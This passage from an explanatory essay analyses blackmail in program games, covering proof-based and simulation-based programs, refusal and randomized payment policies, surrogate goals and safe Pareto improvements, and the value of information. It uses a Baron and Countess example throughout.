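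Tennenholtz's programs work only if both designers submit exactly the same text. As Oesterheld points out, an extra space breaks the match, and so does writing the rule as "defect if the texts differ, otherwise cooperate". In the blackmail game, a stray space in the Countess's program would make the Baron's program reveal the affair, even if both designers wanted (0, 0).

Running the opponent instead would solve this problem but bring back the endless loop. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that avoids the loop by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

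Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each program can find the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, which lets each program find its proof.

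The same reasoning works for blackmail. Suppose the Baron's program stays silent only if it can prove that the Countess pays, and hers pays only if it can prove that he stays silent. Löb's theorem guarantees that he stays silent and she pays. If the designers replace "pays" with "refuses" in both programs, the theorem guarantees that he stays silent and she refuses. Oesterheld makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in these programs. Two programs that each defect if they can prove that the other defects, just as FairBots do with cooperation, will both defect.

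A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so what it does when it finds none also matters. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, of limited length, that its opponent defects. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that fits in ten characters. Threateners can also differ in what they do without a proof. One might threaten only if it can prove that the target would pay, and another might threaten unless it can prove that the target would refuse. The second would threaten a refuser whose code is too long and obscure for it to find that proof, but the first would not. A refuser's designer therefore has a reason to keep the code simple.

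FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The selective payer similarly checks how a threatener treats a refuser.

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its extra check. To show that a FairBot defects against a constant defector, it has to show that the FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. That requires the FairBot's proof system to be consistent, because an inconsistent one could prove anything. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the extra check relies on a system that assumes the first is consistent. A selective payer that relied on proofs would have the same difficulty in showing that a proof-based responsive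 threatener leaves refusers alone, but a refuser doesn't have to prove anything.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, still uses simulation but gives it a way to stop. With a small probability, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs may simulate each other many times, but eventually one cooperates without running another simulation, and each earlier program in the chain copies that cooperation. If the probability of stopping is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average.

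A Baron built this way would stay silent 1% of the time without simulating the Countess. The rest of the time, he would simulate her and reveal the affair if the simulated Countess didn't pay. A Countess who refused would lose 99 on average instead of 100, so the threat would be almost as strong as before.

Oesterheld's program reacts to only one simulated action and can't safely handle more than one opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) addresses these limits by having each program draw a random number of rounds, then simulate a repeated game of that length. If the programs share a source of randomness, this can produce any feasible outcome in which every player gets strictly more than their threat point. Without shared randomness, simulation can't reach all of those outcomes in every game, but Cooper and colleagues prove a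 folk theorem for games like the Baron's, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff.

Payment meets the strict condition, since the Baron gets 10 and the Countess loses less than 100. Refusal doesn't, because it gives the Baron exactly his threat point of 0, but two programs that ignore each other can already achieve refusal. The payment equilibrium needs a Baron who reacts to the Countess, and proofs and simulation mainly make it easier to build programs that react to each other. Proofs and simulation would also help a Countess who wants to refuse threats and still accept good trades.

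### What might select an equilibrium

The case for refusal is somewhat stronger when computation reduces payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) presents a model in which programs' payoffs shrink as they spend more time computing. Suppose that reading code slightly reduces each side's payoff, and that a selective payer meets a stubborn threatener. The Countess's designer could avoid that loss by submitting a program that simply pays. But then the Baron's designer could avoid it too by submitting a program that is always silent, and the Countess would have no reason to pay. Silence and refusal remain an equilibrium, because neither program reads code and so neither can gain by reading less. Some payment equilibria also survive, because Tennenholtz's identical programs punish any change in the text, including one that only saves time.

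Gradual learning can instead favor paying the blackmailer. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace each program with a number that its player adjusts step by step to increase its own payoff. A player's probability of cooperating depends on its own number and, with a weight γ, on the other player's. For symmetric games, they calculate how large γ must be for players who start near even odds to move toward cooperation.

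The same calculation works for the blackmail game, which isn't symmetric, if silence and payment count as the cooperative actions. When the Countess raises her number slightly from even odds, the extra chance of paying lowers her expected payoff in proportion to 10, while the extra chance of silence raises it in proportion to 100γ. She therefore moves toward paying if γ is above 0.1. The Baron moves toward silence at any γ. This describes only their first steps, and it assumes that the Baron's silence already depends on the Countess's willingness to pay. A designer who submits a refuser hopes to face a Baron whose silence doesn't depend on that.

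Experiments with program games haven't settled the matter either. Duclaux and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a repeated version of it and a coin-collecting game, but none of these games involves blackmail.

Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on which programs to submit, as Oesterheld suggests for the prisoner's dilemma. That works well when both prefer the same equilibrium, but the Baron prefers the one in which the Countess pays, and she prefers the one in which she doesn't. If he submits a stubborn threatener and she submits a refuser, their programs belong to different equilibria, and both lose 100.

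## What to do about threateners who will not back down

A refuser does well because its policy affects which threats other agents make. But some threateners would make their threats regardless of any target's policy. Against one of these, the Countess's refusal deters nothing and costs her 100, when she could have paid 10.

### Boulders

Even a driver who never gives in to blackmail would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward her car. The boulder will keep rolling whatever she does, and no policy of hers could have stopped it from coming loose. She would also swerve for an animal too simple to predict her behavior. Critics of refusing blackmail conclude that an agent can gain by making itself as much like a boulder as possible, for instance by giving up its ability to model others.

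The usual reply resembles Yudkowsky's point about the piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If someone pushes a boulder down the hill because drivers swerve, the boulder is a threat from that person. People would push fewer boulders if they knew that drivers wouldn't swerve. It doesn't matter whether the person had this driver in mind, because an expectation about drivers in general is partly an expectation about this driver.

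A messenger with no authority to negotiate is a similar case. A company may hire customer service staff who can only reject complaints, but it chose to give them no discretion, so a customer's policy can still influence the company. Eviction for unpaid rent is different, because the landlord does it to let the apartment to someone who will pay, and would do so even if the prospect of eviction never made anyone pay. So a tenant who never gives in to threats still pays the rent.

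The advice is then to give in to threateners that would have existed anyway and to refuse those that exist because targets give in. The two kinds may have identical code. Suppose one designer runs the Countess's program in private, finds that it pays, and then submits a Baron with a single rule, "reveal the affair unless she pays". Another designer, who has never thought about targets, copies the same rule from an old program. The Countess cannot tell the two Barons apart by reading their code, because the first designer's check took place before that Baron was written and left no trace in it.

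### How many stubborn threateners a refuser can afford

If the Countess can't tell stubborn threateners from responsive ones, she needs one answer for both. Let *q* be the share who are stubborn. If she always refuses, she loses 100*q* on average, and if she always pays, she loses 10. Refusing is therefore better only if *q* is below 10%. This threshold is the price divided by the harm, so when a small demand is backed by a terrible threat, as in Schwarz's one-dollar case, refusing is better only if stubborn threateners are very rare.

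The value of *q* also depends on whether designers will revise their programs when they learn that the Countess refuses. Suppose that 70 of 100 threateners are responsive, 25 are stubborn because their designers expected targets to pay, and 5 would be stubborn regardless. If the designers of those 25 revise their programs, only 5 threateners harm her, and her average loss is 5. If nobody will revise them, 30 threateners harm her, and her average loss is 30. The reply about boulders depends on the designers revising their programs, but people who would pay usually have in mind a threatener whose program is already final.

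### Paying some of the time

The Countess can also pay with a set probability. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game, which is to accept unfair splits just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by being greedy. In his example with children dividing 12 candies, a child offered 5 accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time. The children understand that a rejection isn't a punishment, and a child who has made an honest mistake about what is fair loses very little on average.

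Simpler rules do worse (see the reference page *ultimatum game*). If two agents reject everything below what they consider fair, they get nothing whenever their estimates differ even slightly, say $5 and $4.99. An agent that accepts every offer will get low ones from anyone who can predict it.

The rule extends to threats. If the Countess pays with probability *x*, a threat is worth 10*x* − 100(1 − *x*) to the Baron. If *x* is below 100/110, or about 91%, this is less than the 0 he gets from staying silent. He needed the same 91% confidence before threatening her. A responsive Baron therefore leaves her alone, as he would a refuser. A stubborn Baron usually gets his money, and her average loss to him falls from 100 to about 18. Since only stubborn Barons threaten her, she loses about 18*q* on average, which is better than always paying as long as *q* is below 55%.

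The Baron must not be able to predict her random choice. If his program can run hers with the same random numbers, he will find out whether she is going to pay and threaten her only when she is. She would then pay in about ten cases out of eleven, and her policy would deter very little.

The method works well for the Countess because exposure is so harmful to the Baron. In general, if the threatener gains *g* when the target pays and loses *c* when the target refuses, the target must keep the probability of paying below *c*/(*g* + *c*). The newly elected mayor faces a crime boss who gains 20 from payment and loses only 1 from a refusal, so the mayor must pay less than 1 time in 21.

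| | Baron and Countess | Crime boss and mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain if the target pays | 10 | 20 |
| Threatener's loss if the target refuses | 100 | 1 |
| Target's loss from paying, or from refusing | 10, or 100 | 10, or 100 |
| Limit on the probability of paying | 91% | 4.8% |
| Target's average loss to a stubborn threatener at that limit | 18 | 96 |
| Share of stubborn threateners below which this beats always paying | 55% | 10.4% |

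The mayor gains almost nothing compared with always refusing, but in the game of chicken the gain is large. Suppose a crash costs each driver 100, and when only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. If both think it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, the toss is worth 2 to each on average. A driver can then swerve 97% of the time against an opponent who refuses to swerve, and the opponent will still average less than 2.

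### What the target has to know

The Countess has to know the Baron's payoffs to set the probability of paying. Suppose she pays 90% of the time because she believes he would lose 100 by exposing her, but he would really lose only 50. The limit is then 50/60, or about 83%, and threatening her earns him 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out their threats. Supporters of the method advise a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to pay at all, but the Countess would then risk the full loss of 100 again.

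Bargaining also requires the two sides to agree, at least roughly, on what is fair. The vase is worth 60 to its owner and 100 to a buyer. If the buyer considers 80 fair, a seller who insists on 90 asks for a gain of 30 instead of 20, so she accepts with a probability just below 2/3. If she considers 70 fair, she accepts with a probability just below 1/3. In that case, they miss a trade worth 40 to them together about two times out of three, even though the seller may honestly believe that 90 is fair.

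One critic argued that in complicated disputes, the parties could waste almost as much as if they never gave in, unless they revise their ideas of fairness after a rejection. But others can push an agent that does this into accepting less by rejecting its idea of fairness. A supporter replied that children learning to play together might revise their ideas, but an adult dealing with strangers probably shouldn't.

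A proposer can also gain by trying again after a refusal. If it first asks to keep $9 of $10, which succeeds about 5 times in 9, and offers an even split when that fails, it averages about $7.20. Likewise, a Baron who can quietly drop his threat after a refusal and try again next week will eventually get his money. The Countess could prevent this by making one random choice for each secret and keeping to it. In ordinary bargaining, however, an agent that refuses to reconsider will miss good deals when the other side learns something new and returns with a better offer. Participants in one discussion of the method had no rule for telling such an offer from a tactic.

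The arithmetic also doesn't show that any particular decision theory recommends the policy. When someone asked whether a formal version of the theory could derive the policy, another participant recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

### Threats against a group

A target's policy protects her only if the threatener's decision about her depends on it. *Blackmail, continued* uses American plea bargaining as an example of a threat against a whole group. Prosecutors pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally need to try someone who turned down the offer and secure a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that he always turns down such offers makes prosecutors more likely to choose him for that trial.

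If everyone refused, the threat wouldn't be worth making. Suppose a share *r* of the group refuses and the threatener can't tell who they are. With the Baron's payoffs, the threatener gains 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* per target, which is positive when *r* is below 1/11, or about 9%. With the crime boss's payoffs, threatening everyone is profitable until about 95% of the group refuses.

A commenter suggested that refusers form a mutual defense fund and advertise their membership. Another replied that ten refusers among a thousand payers would still be vulnerable. With the Baron's payoffs, he would collect 10,000 from the payers and lose 1,000 on the refusers, who would lose 100 each without protecting anyone. Paying with a set probability doesn't help a lone target either, because she would lose about 18 on average, while her neighbors pay 10.

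A threatener who could identify the refusers might leave them alone, but only if the payers knew he could identify them. Otherwise, payers who saw him spare a refuser might conclude that he would spare them too if they refused. So he may have a reason to harm a target even if he knows she will never pay. *Blackmail, continued* concludes that an agent that follows updateless choice perfectly must sometimes give in if the other agents are less rational and can't read one another's minds.

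Some threateners ignore who the target is. One commenter compared a typical prosecutor to a short script that threatens everybody, treats those who plead guilty reasonably, and pursues the rest as hard as possible. Another pointed out that prosecutors follow the script because it works, so in principle defendants could influence them. But the script will still work if only a few defendants refuse to plead guilty.

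A large, organized group could resist a threatener who will not back down. A commenter cited estimates that 90% or more of criminal cases end in plea bargains, so if all defendants demanded a trial, the courts would face ten to twenty times their present workload. The commenter remembered reading about an attempt to organize this in one district, but not how it turned out, and guessed that it had failed. Each defendant does better by accepting a deal while the others hold out, so they face something very close to a prisoner's dilemma.

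### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

A threatener might still carry out a threat under any of these policies, so another approach is to make that outcome less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an additional goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. In his example, an agent comes to care more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across than about its own survival. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing the agent. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer goes ahead, the only result is that the sphere gets made.

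The Countess's designer could write a program that treats the Baron burning 100 units of his own money as just as bad as exposure. Carrying out either threat would cost him 100, and her program would be equally likely to pay, so he would lose nothing by threatening to burn the money. If she refused and he carried out that threat, the result would be (−100, 0) instead of (−100, −100). This surrogate goal doesn't prevent payment, so she might still pay him 10.

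The program has to pay exactly as often under the new threat as under the old one. If it paid less often when the Baron threatened to burn money, he would go back to threatening exposure, and if it paid more often, he would collect more. Baumann also worries that threateners might harm something agents really care about to punish them for adopting a goal that makes threats less profitable.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent is equally willing to give in to threats against its surrogate goal and its original goal, the threatener is indifferent between them and might still choose the harmful one. The paper suggests that the agent could be slightly less willing to give in when the threat is against its original goal.

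The threatener must also believe that the agent has the new goal. But an agent that has adopted the goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Readable code would solve this. Changing conditions are a harder problem. New mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, for instance, which would make threats to create them more attractive. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

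A surrogate goal does not help against a natural boulder or a stubborn Baron whose program never reads the Countess's code, because neither will switch to a different threat. It helps when a threatener reads the code but the two sides still end up in a fight, for instance because each expected the other to give way.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, using 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

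Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly. In a three-step method that did much better, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and answered the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Additional training matched the original behavior slightly more closely, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on other tasks. The prompts needed adjusting first, because some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested only how targets respond, so they don't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

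### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in bargaining that can't leave either side worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert with an army or hold back. If both representatives demand it, the countries fight a war and get −3 each. If only one does, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1.

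The countries can instead agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If the demands clash, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries only have to assume that the representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and that they will never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. The countries don't need to predict what their representatives will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

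*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to players who can also destroy money, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. In one example, a version of chicken, the players agree in advance what each pair of moves will lead to, then write their moves on paper. The agreement changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each player gets −2 from a crash instead of −9, and no outcome is worse for anyone. Because every payoff changes by the same formula, each player has the same reasons as before for choosing one move over another. With contracts that involve outsiders, such improvements exist in almost every game in which one player's gain isn't always exactly the other's loss.

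*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that read each other's code and renegotiate. Each contains a default program and works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If another outcome would be better for both, each program proposes a replacement outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

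DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least up to a guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. One assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish a program for being able to renegotiate.

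In the blackmail game, the efficient outcomes range from payment at (10, −10) to silence at (0, 0), so each player's minimum among them is 0 for the Baron and −10 for the Countess. A stubborn Baron and a refusing Countess who can both renegotiate would get at least (0, −10) instead of (−100, −100). For example, she could hand over 10 and he could destroy it. Each would do at least as well as by giving in completely.

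But renegotiation also makes threatening safer. The Baron used to need 91% confidence that she would pay, because he would lose 100 if she refused. If he can count on renegotiation to limit his loss to 0, he has a reason to threaten her even when she will probably refuse. She may therefore agree to renegotiate only if his willingness to threaten doesn't depend on her agreeing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda treats this as an open problem. It considers requiring that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in renegotiation or, more strictly, on whether the agent expects it to.

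The agenda has three parts: testing whether current AI models make choices that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, working out which early decisions could do so, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI systems. According to the agenda, advanced systems will probably use these methods by default, but the risk is that they or their developers might rule the methods out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

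An agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it already has the goal when it decides what to demand, it will care about the threats its demands provoke, and so has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make the threats harmless, it has less reason to limit what it demands.

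## Whether reading the opponent's code helps or harms

A stubborn Baron benefits when the Countess reads in his code that he will not back down, so she might do better if she couldn't read it. This seems to conflict with a well-known result about people who make decisions alone.

### Free information for a lone decision-maker

The *value of information* is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with a piece of knowledge and without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value for someone deciding alone. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

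*Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a one-dollar bet on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose you give the horse an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster, who you think is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, offers you a free forecast. You give Red Rum a 70% chance of winning if the tipster predicts a win and a 30% chance otherwise. If the tipster predicts a win, you bet and expect to gain 40 cents. Otherwise you keep your dollar, so listening is worth 20 cents on average. The general proof is that someone who knows the answer to a question can pick the best act for each possible answer, which is at least as good as picking one act for all of them.

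The theorem assumes that you maximize expected utility, that you update your beliefs correctly, and that looking doesn't affect anything your payoff depends on. Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which the theorem fails because your vision is blurred. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of 60 positions, and a glance tells you which one only to within one position. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or for one that pays $1 if it is odd. Before looking, you value each bet at 50 cents and buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand points, looking leads you to buy the losing bet. The example assumes that you can't tell exactly what your own evidence is, which some philosophers dispute.

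### Why games are different

Other players may change what they do because of what someone knows or can find out, whereas a tip about Red Rum doesn't change how fast the horse runs. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as one of the main differences between competitive and noncompetitive decisions. Good's condition about looking can therefore fail.

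*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses the example of two rival manufacturers who each decide how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If the second manufacturer sees the first one's output before choosing, the first can produce 6, knowing that the second's best response is to produce only 3. The price falls to 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second manufacturer earns 7 less than when it couldn't see its rival's output, even though it responds as well as it can.

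An outsider can exploit this effect too. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) models a "maven", someone who doesn't play but has information that matters to the players. The maven can change which outcomes are equilibria by choosing what to tell the players.

More information helps everyone in some games, but *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) shows that unless one of the possible outcomes is best for every player, there is some game with the same range of payoffs in which a player would prefer to know less. The Baron likes (10, −10) best and the Countess likes (0, 0) best, so their payoffs don't guarantee that more information will help them both.

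A player may prefer not to receive information because the other players would know about it, as Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) summarize Abraham Neyman's point in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the usual comparison between having information and not having it is between two different games. If both situations belong to one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player can't end up worse off in equilibrium.

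### What reading costs a Countess who gives in

Suppose the Countess always chooses the act with the best effects, given what she knows. If she can read the Baron's code, he binds himself, she sees this, and she pays, which leaves her with −10.

Suppose she can't read his code and he knows this. He can write to her that he is bound, but she has no evidence of it, and an unbound Baron would rather keep quiet after a refusal. Her answer will be the same whether or not he has really bound himself, so binding himself gains him nothing, and he would lose 100 by it if she refused. He leaves her alone and both get 0. Being able to read his code therefore leaves this Countess 10 worse off.

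*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) presents a model in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, and always plays a best response to what the simulation shows. If simulating lowers her payoff by 1, a Countess who simulates a stubborn Baron ends up with −11, because she learns of his commitment and gives in. The paper acknowledges that the best-response assumption limits how widely its results apply. The assumption rules out a Countess who sees the commitment and still refuses.

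Neyman's point also applies here, because being able to read the Baron's code never hurts the Countess if his beliefs are held fixed. Suppose he can't tell whether she can read it, and thinks she can with probability *h*. If he binds himself, she pays if she can read his code and refuses if she can't, so his expected payoff is 10*h* − 100(1 − *h*). This is positive only if *h* is above 10/11. Below that, he leaves her alone and she gets 0 whether or not she can read his code. Above it, he binds himself, and she loses 10 if she can read it and 100 if she can't. She loses the 10 only because he expects her to read his code, and in a program game he can see in her code whether she does.

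Such a Countess would pay up to 10 to have the Baron's code visibly withheld from her, and the Baron would pay up to 10 to let her see it.

### Reading without giving in

A Countess who would pay to avoid reading her opponent's code violates Yudkowsky's principle that more knowledge should not harm a rational agent, because the agent can always act as if it knew less. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he called this principle a central intuition behind his theory.

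Ahmed and Salow defend a similar principle, Conditionality, for people deciding alone. Under this principle, you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. Doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as one way to do this, so your new options include all the old ones, and the best of them can't be worse than before.

If the question is whether the Baron is bound, the Countess has these options:

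- pay either way
- refuse either way
- pay only if he is bound
- pay only if he isn't bound

A Countess who can't read the Baron's code has only the first two options. Reading it gives her the others as well, and she loses nothing if she can still choose to refuse either way and keep to that choice. A Countess who reconsiders after reading can't keep to it, because once she sees that the Baron is bound, she prefers paying (−10) to refusing (−100). She then pays only if he is bound, instead of refusing either way, so he binds himself.

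A refuser's program may read every line of the Baron's commitment, but it gives the same answer as if it hadn't. A responsive Baron sees this and makes no threat, so she gets 0 whether or not she can read his code. Yudkowsky's principle holds in this case because she refuses. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes a similar case from a board game. A friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo fully understood the commitment and didn't comply.

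The principle can still fail if someone penalizes knowledge directly. A designer could write a Baron that exposes any Countess whose program reads his, whatever she does with what she learns. Even a Countess who refuses to pay would then lose 100 by reading. Yudkowsky claimed reflective consistency for his theory only on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes, and not otherwise on its algorithm. A problem with this Baron falls outside that class. A designer would also have little reason to write him, since he loses 100 by exposing a Countess who refuses and gains nothing.

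### Chicken and rock-paper-scissors

In chicken, a driver who sees her opponent throw out his steering wheel is in the same position as the Countess. If she always chooses the best response to what she sees, she swerves. If he knew that she was blindfolded, throwing out the wheel would gain him nothing, because she couldn't react to it.

But blindfolds are dangerous if both drivers wear them. Each might throw out the wheel without knowing that the other has done the same, and they would crash. A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined a driver throwing out the wheel, then looking up to see the other driver's steering gear in the air. He also noted that a driver who sees the opponent throw out the wheel has gained information and may have other choices, such as stopping the car and getting out.

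Reading the opponent helps in rock-paper-scissors. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player choosing at random averages 0, while one who can read the other's move wins every time. Even if the opponent knows about this, he can't turn it against her, because she can always go back to choosing at random. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in such games more information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that each player gains from knowing more in games where both lack some information. A threat like the Baron's can't arise in a zero-sum game, because it needs an outcome that is bad for both sides.

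In trade, reading the other side's code can help or harm. Another commenter mentioned a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price, so each would like the other to name a figure first. Reading the seller's program helps the buyer of the vase if it shows that the vase is worth only 60 to him. It hurts her if it shows that he has committed to accept nothing below 99 and she accepts any price that leaves her better off. She then gains 1, when she would have gained 20 at a price of 80.

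### What the refuser gives up

The refuser loses nothing by ignoring the Baron's commitment if every threatener responds to her policy, but she does lose something if a few don't. Suppose that 5% of threateners are stubborn, meaning that their behavior doesn't depend on what targets do. This is below the 10% at which a Countess who can't tell which threateners are stubborn should start paying. If she always refuses, she loses 5 on average. If she can read their code and pays only the stubborn ones, she loses 10 in 5% of cases, or 0.5 on average, so reading their code saves her 4.5.

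More generally, if a fixed share *q* is stubborn, reading is worth 90*q* when *q* is at most 10% and 10(1 − *q*) when it is higher. The value peaks at 9 when *q* is 10%, where a Countess who can't read loses 10 on average whether she pays or refuses.

This calculation assumes the threateners stay the same whatever she does, as Good's theorem assumes of the horse. But a selective payer gives 10 to a stubborn program and nothing to a responsive one, so the designers of the responsive 95% have a reason to switch. If a share *s* of them do, her average loss is 0.5 + 9.5*s*. She does worse than the refuser once about 47% have switched, and if all of them switch, she loses 10 every time. Her ability to pick out stubborn threateners then leaves her 5 worse off than if she had refused them all.

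| Countess's policy | Average loss if 5% are stubborn and the rest can't change | Average loss if the rest can become stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Pay only stubborn threateners | 0.5 | Up to 10 |
| Pay any threat slightly less than 10 times in 11 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row is the random policy adapted from Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game. The Countess can follow it without reading any code, and it gives designers no reason to switch to stubborn threateners, as long as they can't predict her random choice. When threateners can't change, reading gains her only about 0.4 over this policy. When they can, she would have to refuse stubborn ones as often as the random policy does to keep others from becoming stubborn, so reading gains her nothing.

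The refuser is safe because she doesn't use the code to find the stubborn threateners and pay them. She can still use it in ways that don't reward anyone for threatening her. For example, if she learns from the code that exposure is coming and can prepare well enough to cut the damage from 100 to 60, her average loss falls from 5 to 3.

It is harder to decide how she should respond to news about threateners in general. Suppose she adopts a policy of refusing because she expects 5% of threateners to be stubborn, then learns that 30% are. If she keeps refusing, she loses 30 on average, whereas she would lose 10 by paying. If the stubborn programs were all written before anyone could read a target's code, and nobody will write more, she can safely switch to paying. If designers wrote them hoping she would switch, then switching rewards those designers. A policy chosen in advance can include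 instructions for both cases, but only if its designer thought of them. Critics of updateless choice therefore object that an agent can make all information harmless only by relying on beliefs it held when it knew very little.

### Threateners who will not look

A threatener may also prefer not to be able to read the target's code. A Baron who reads a refuser's code keeps quiet and gets 0. If he can't read the Countess's code, a policy of refusing can't deter him, and she will give him 10 if she is a selective payer who sees this. But as with any stubborn threatener, his threat is worth making only if he is more than 91% sure that she isn't a refuser.

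Visible ignorance works as a commitment because an agent can't react to information it can't receive. A broken receiver helped the parachutist for the same reason. According to Game Theory 101, a teaching website, ignorance can make a strategy credible when a better-informed player would abandon it. The site discusses cooperative strategies, but the reasoning also applies to threats.

An agent that merely can't read its opponent's code is less committed than a driver who has thrown away her steering wheel. It is more like a blindfolded driver, who can't react to her opponent but can still swerve. A Countess who can't read code might pay everyone who writes to her, and a Baron who can't read code might back down after a refusal. Being unable to read code helps the Baron only if he has also committed to revealing the affair if she refuses, and the Countess can see both his commitment and his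 inability to read her code.

She may still be able to deter the Baron's designer. Even if the Baron can't read code, his designer may be able to, and a designer who knows that she will refuse gains nothing and loses 100 by sending him. She could therefore make her policy so widely known that no designer can miss it, or send the kind of one-sided proof of her source code that Dai described. If her code is freely available and a designer refuses to read it, she can also treat his refusal as evidence, because he probably expects the code to contain something that would deter him. None of this works against an old script that nobody deliberately made ignorant of her code, because it would have threatened her whatever her policy was.

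The Countess's designer can also make her blind and firm. If being blind and firm is a good idea for the Baron, it may look like one for the Countess too, and if both do it they end at (−100, −100). Yudkowsky made a related point about agents that act on random noise to stop resembling one another. An agent that does this has a clear motive, which others in the same position will share. He thought an agent could get away with this only if it had really unusual reasons, like those of a mind that told itself "This doesn't follow, but I'm going to believe it anyway!"

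### Disclosure with conditions attached

A program's code can reveal private facts as well as commitments, and its owner may want to share those facts with some readers and hide them from others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) begins with an example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first country offers to split it without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

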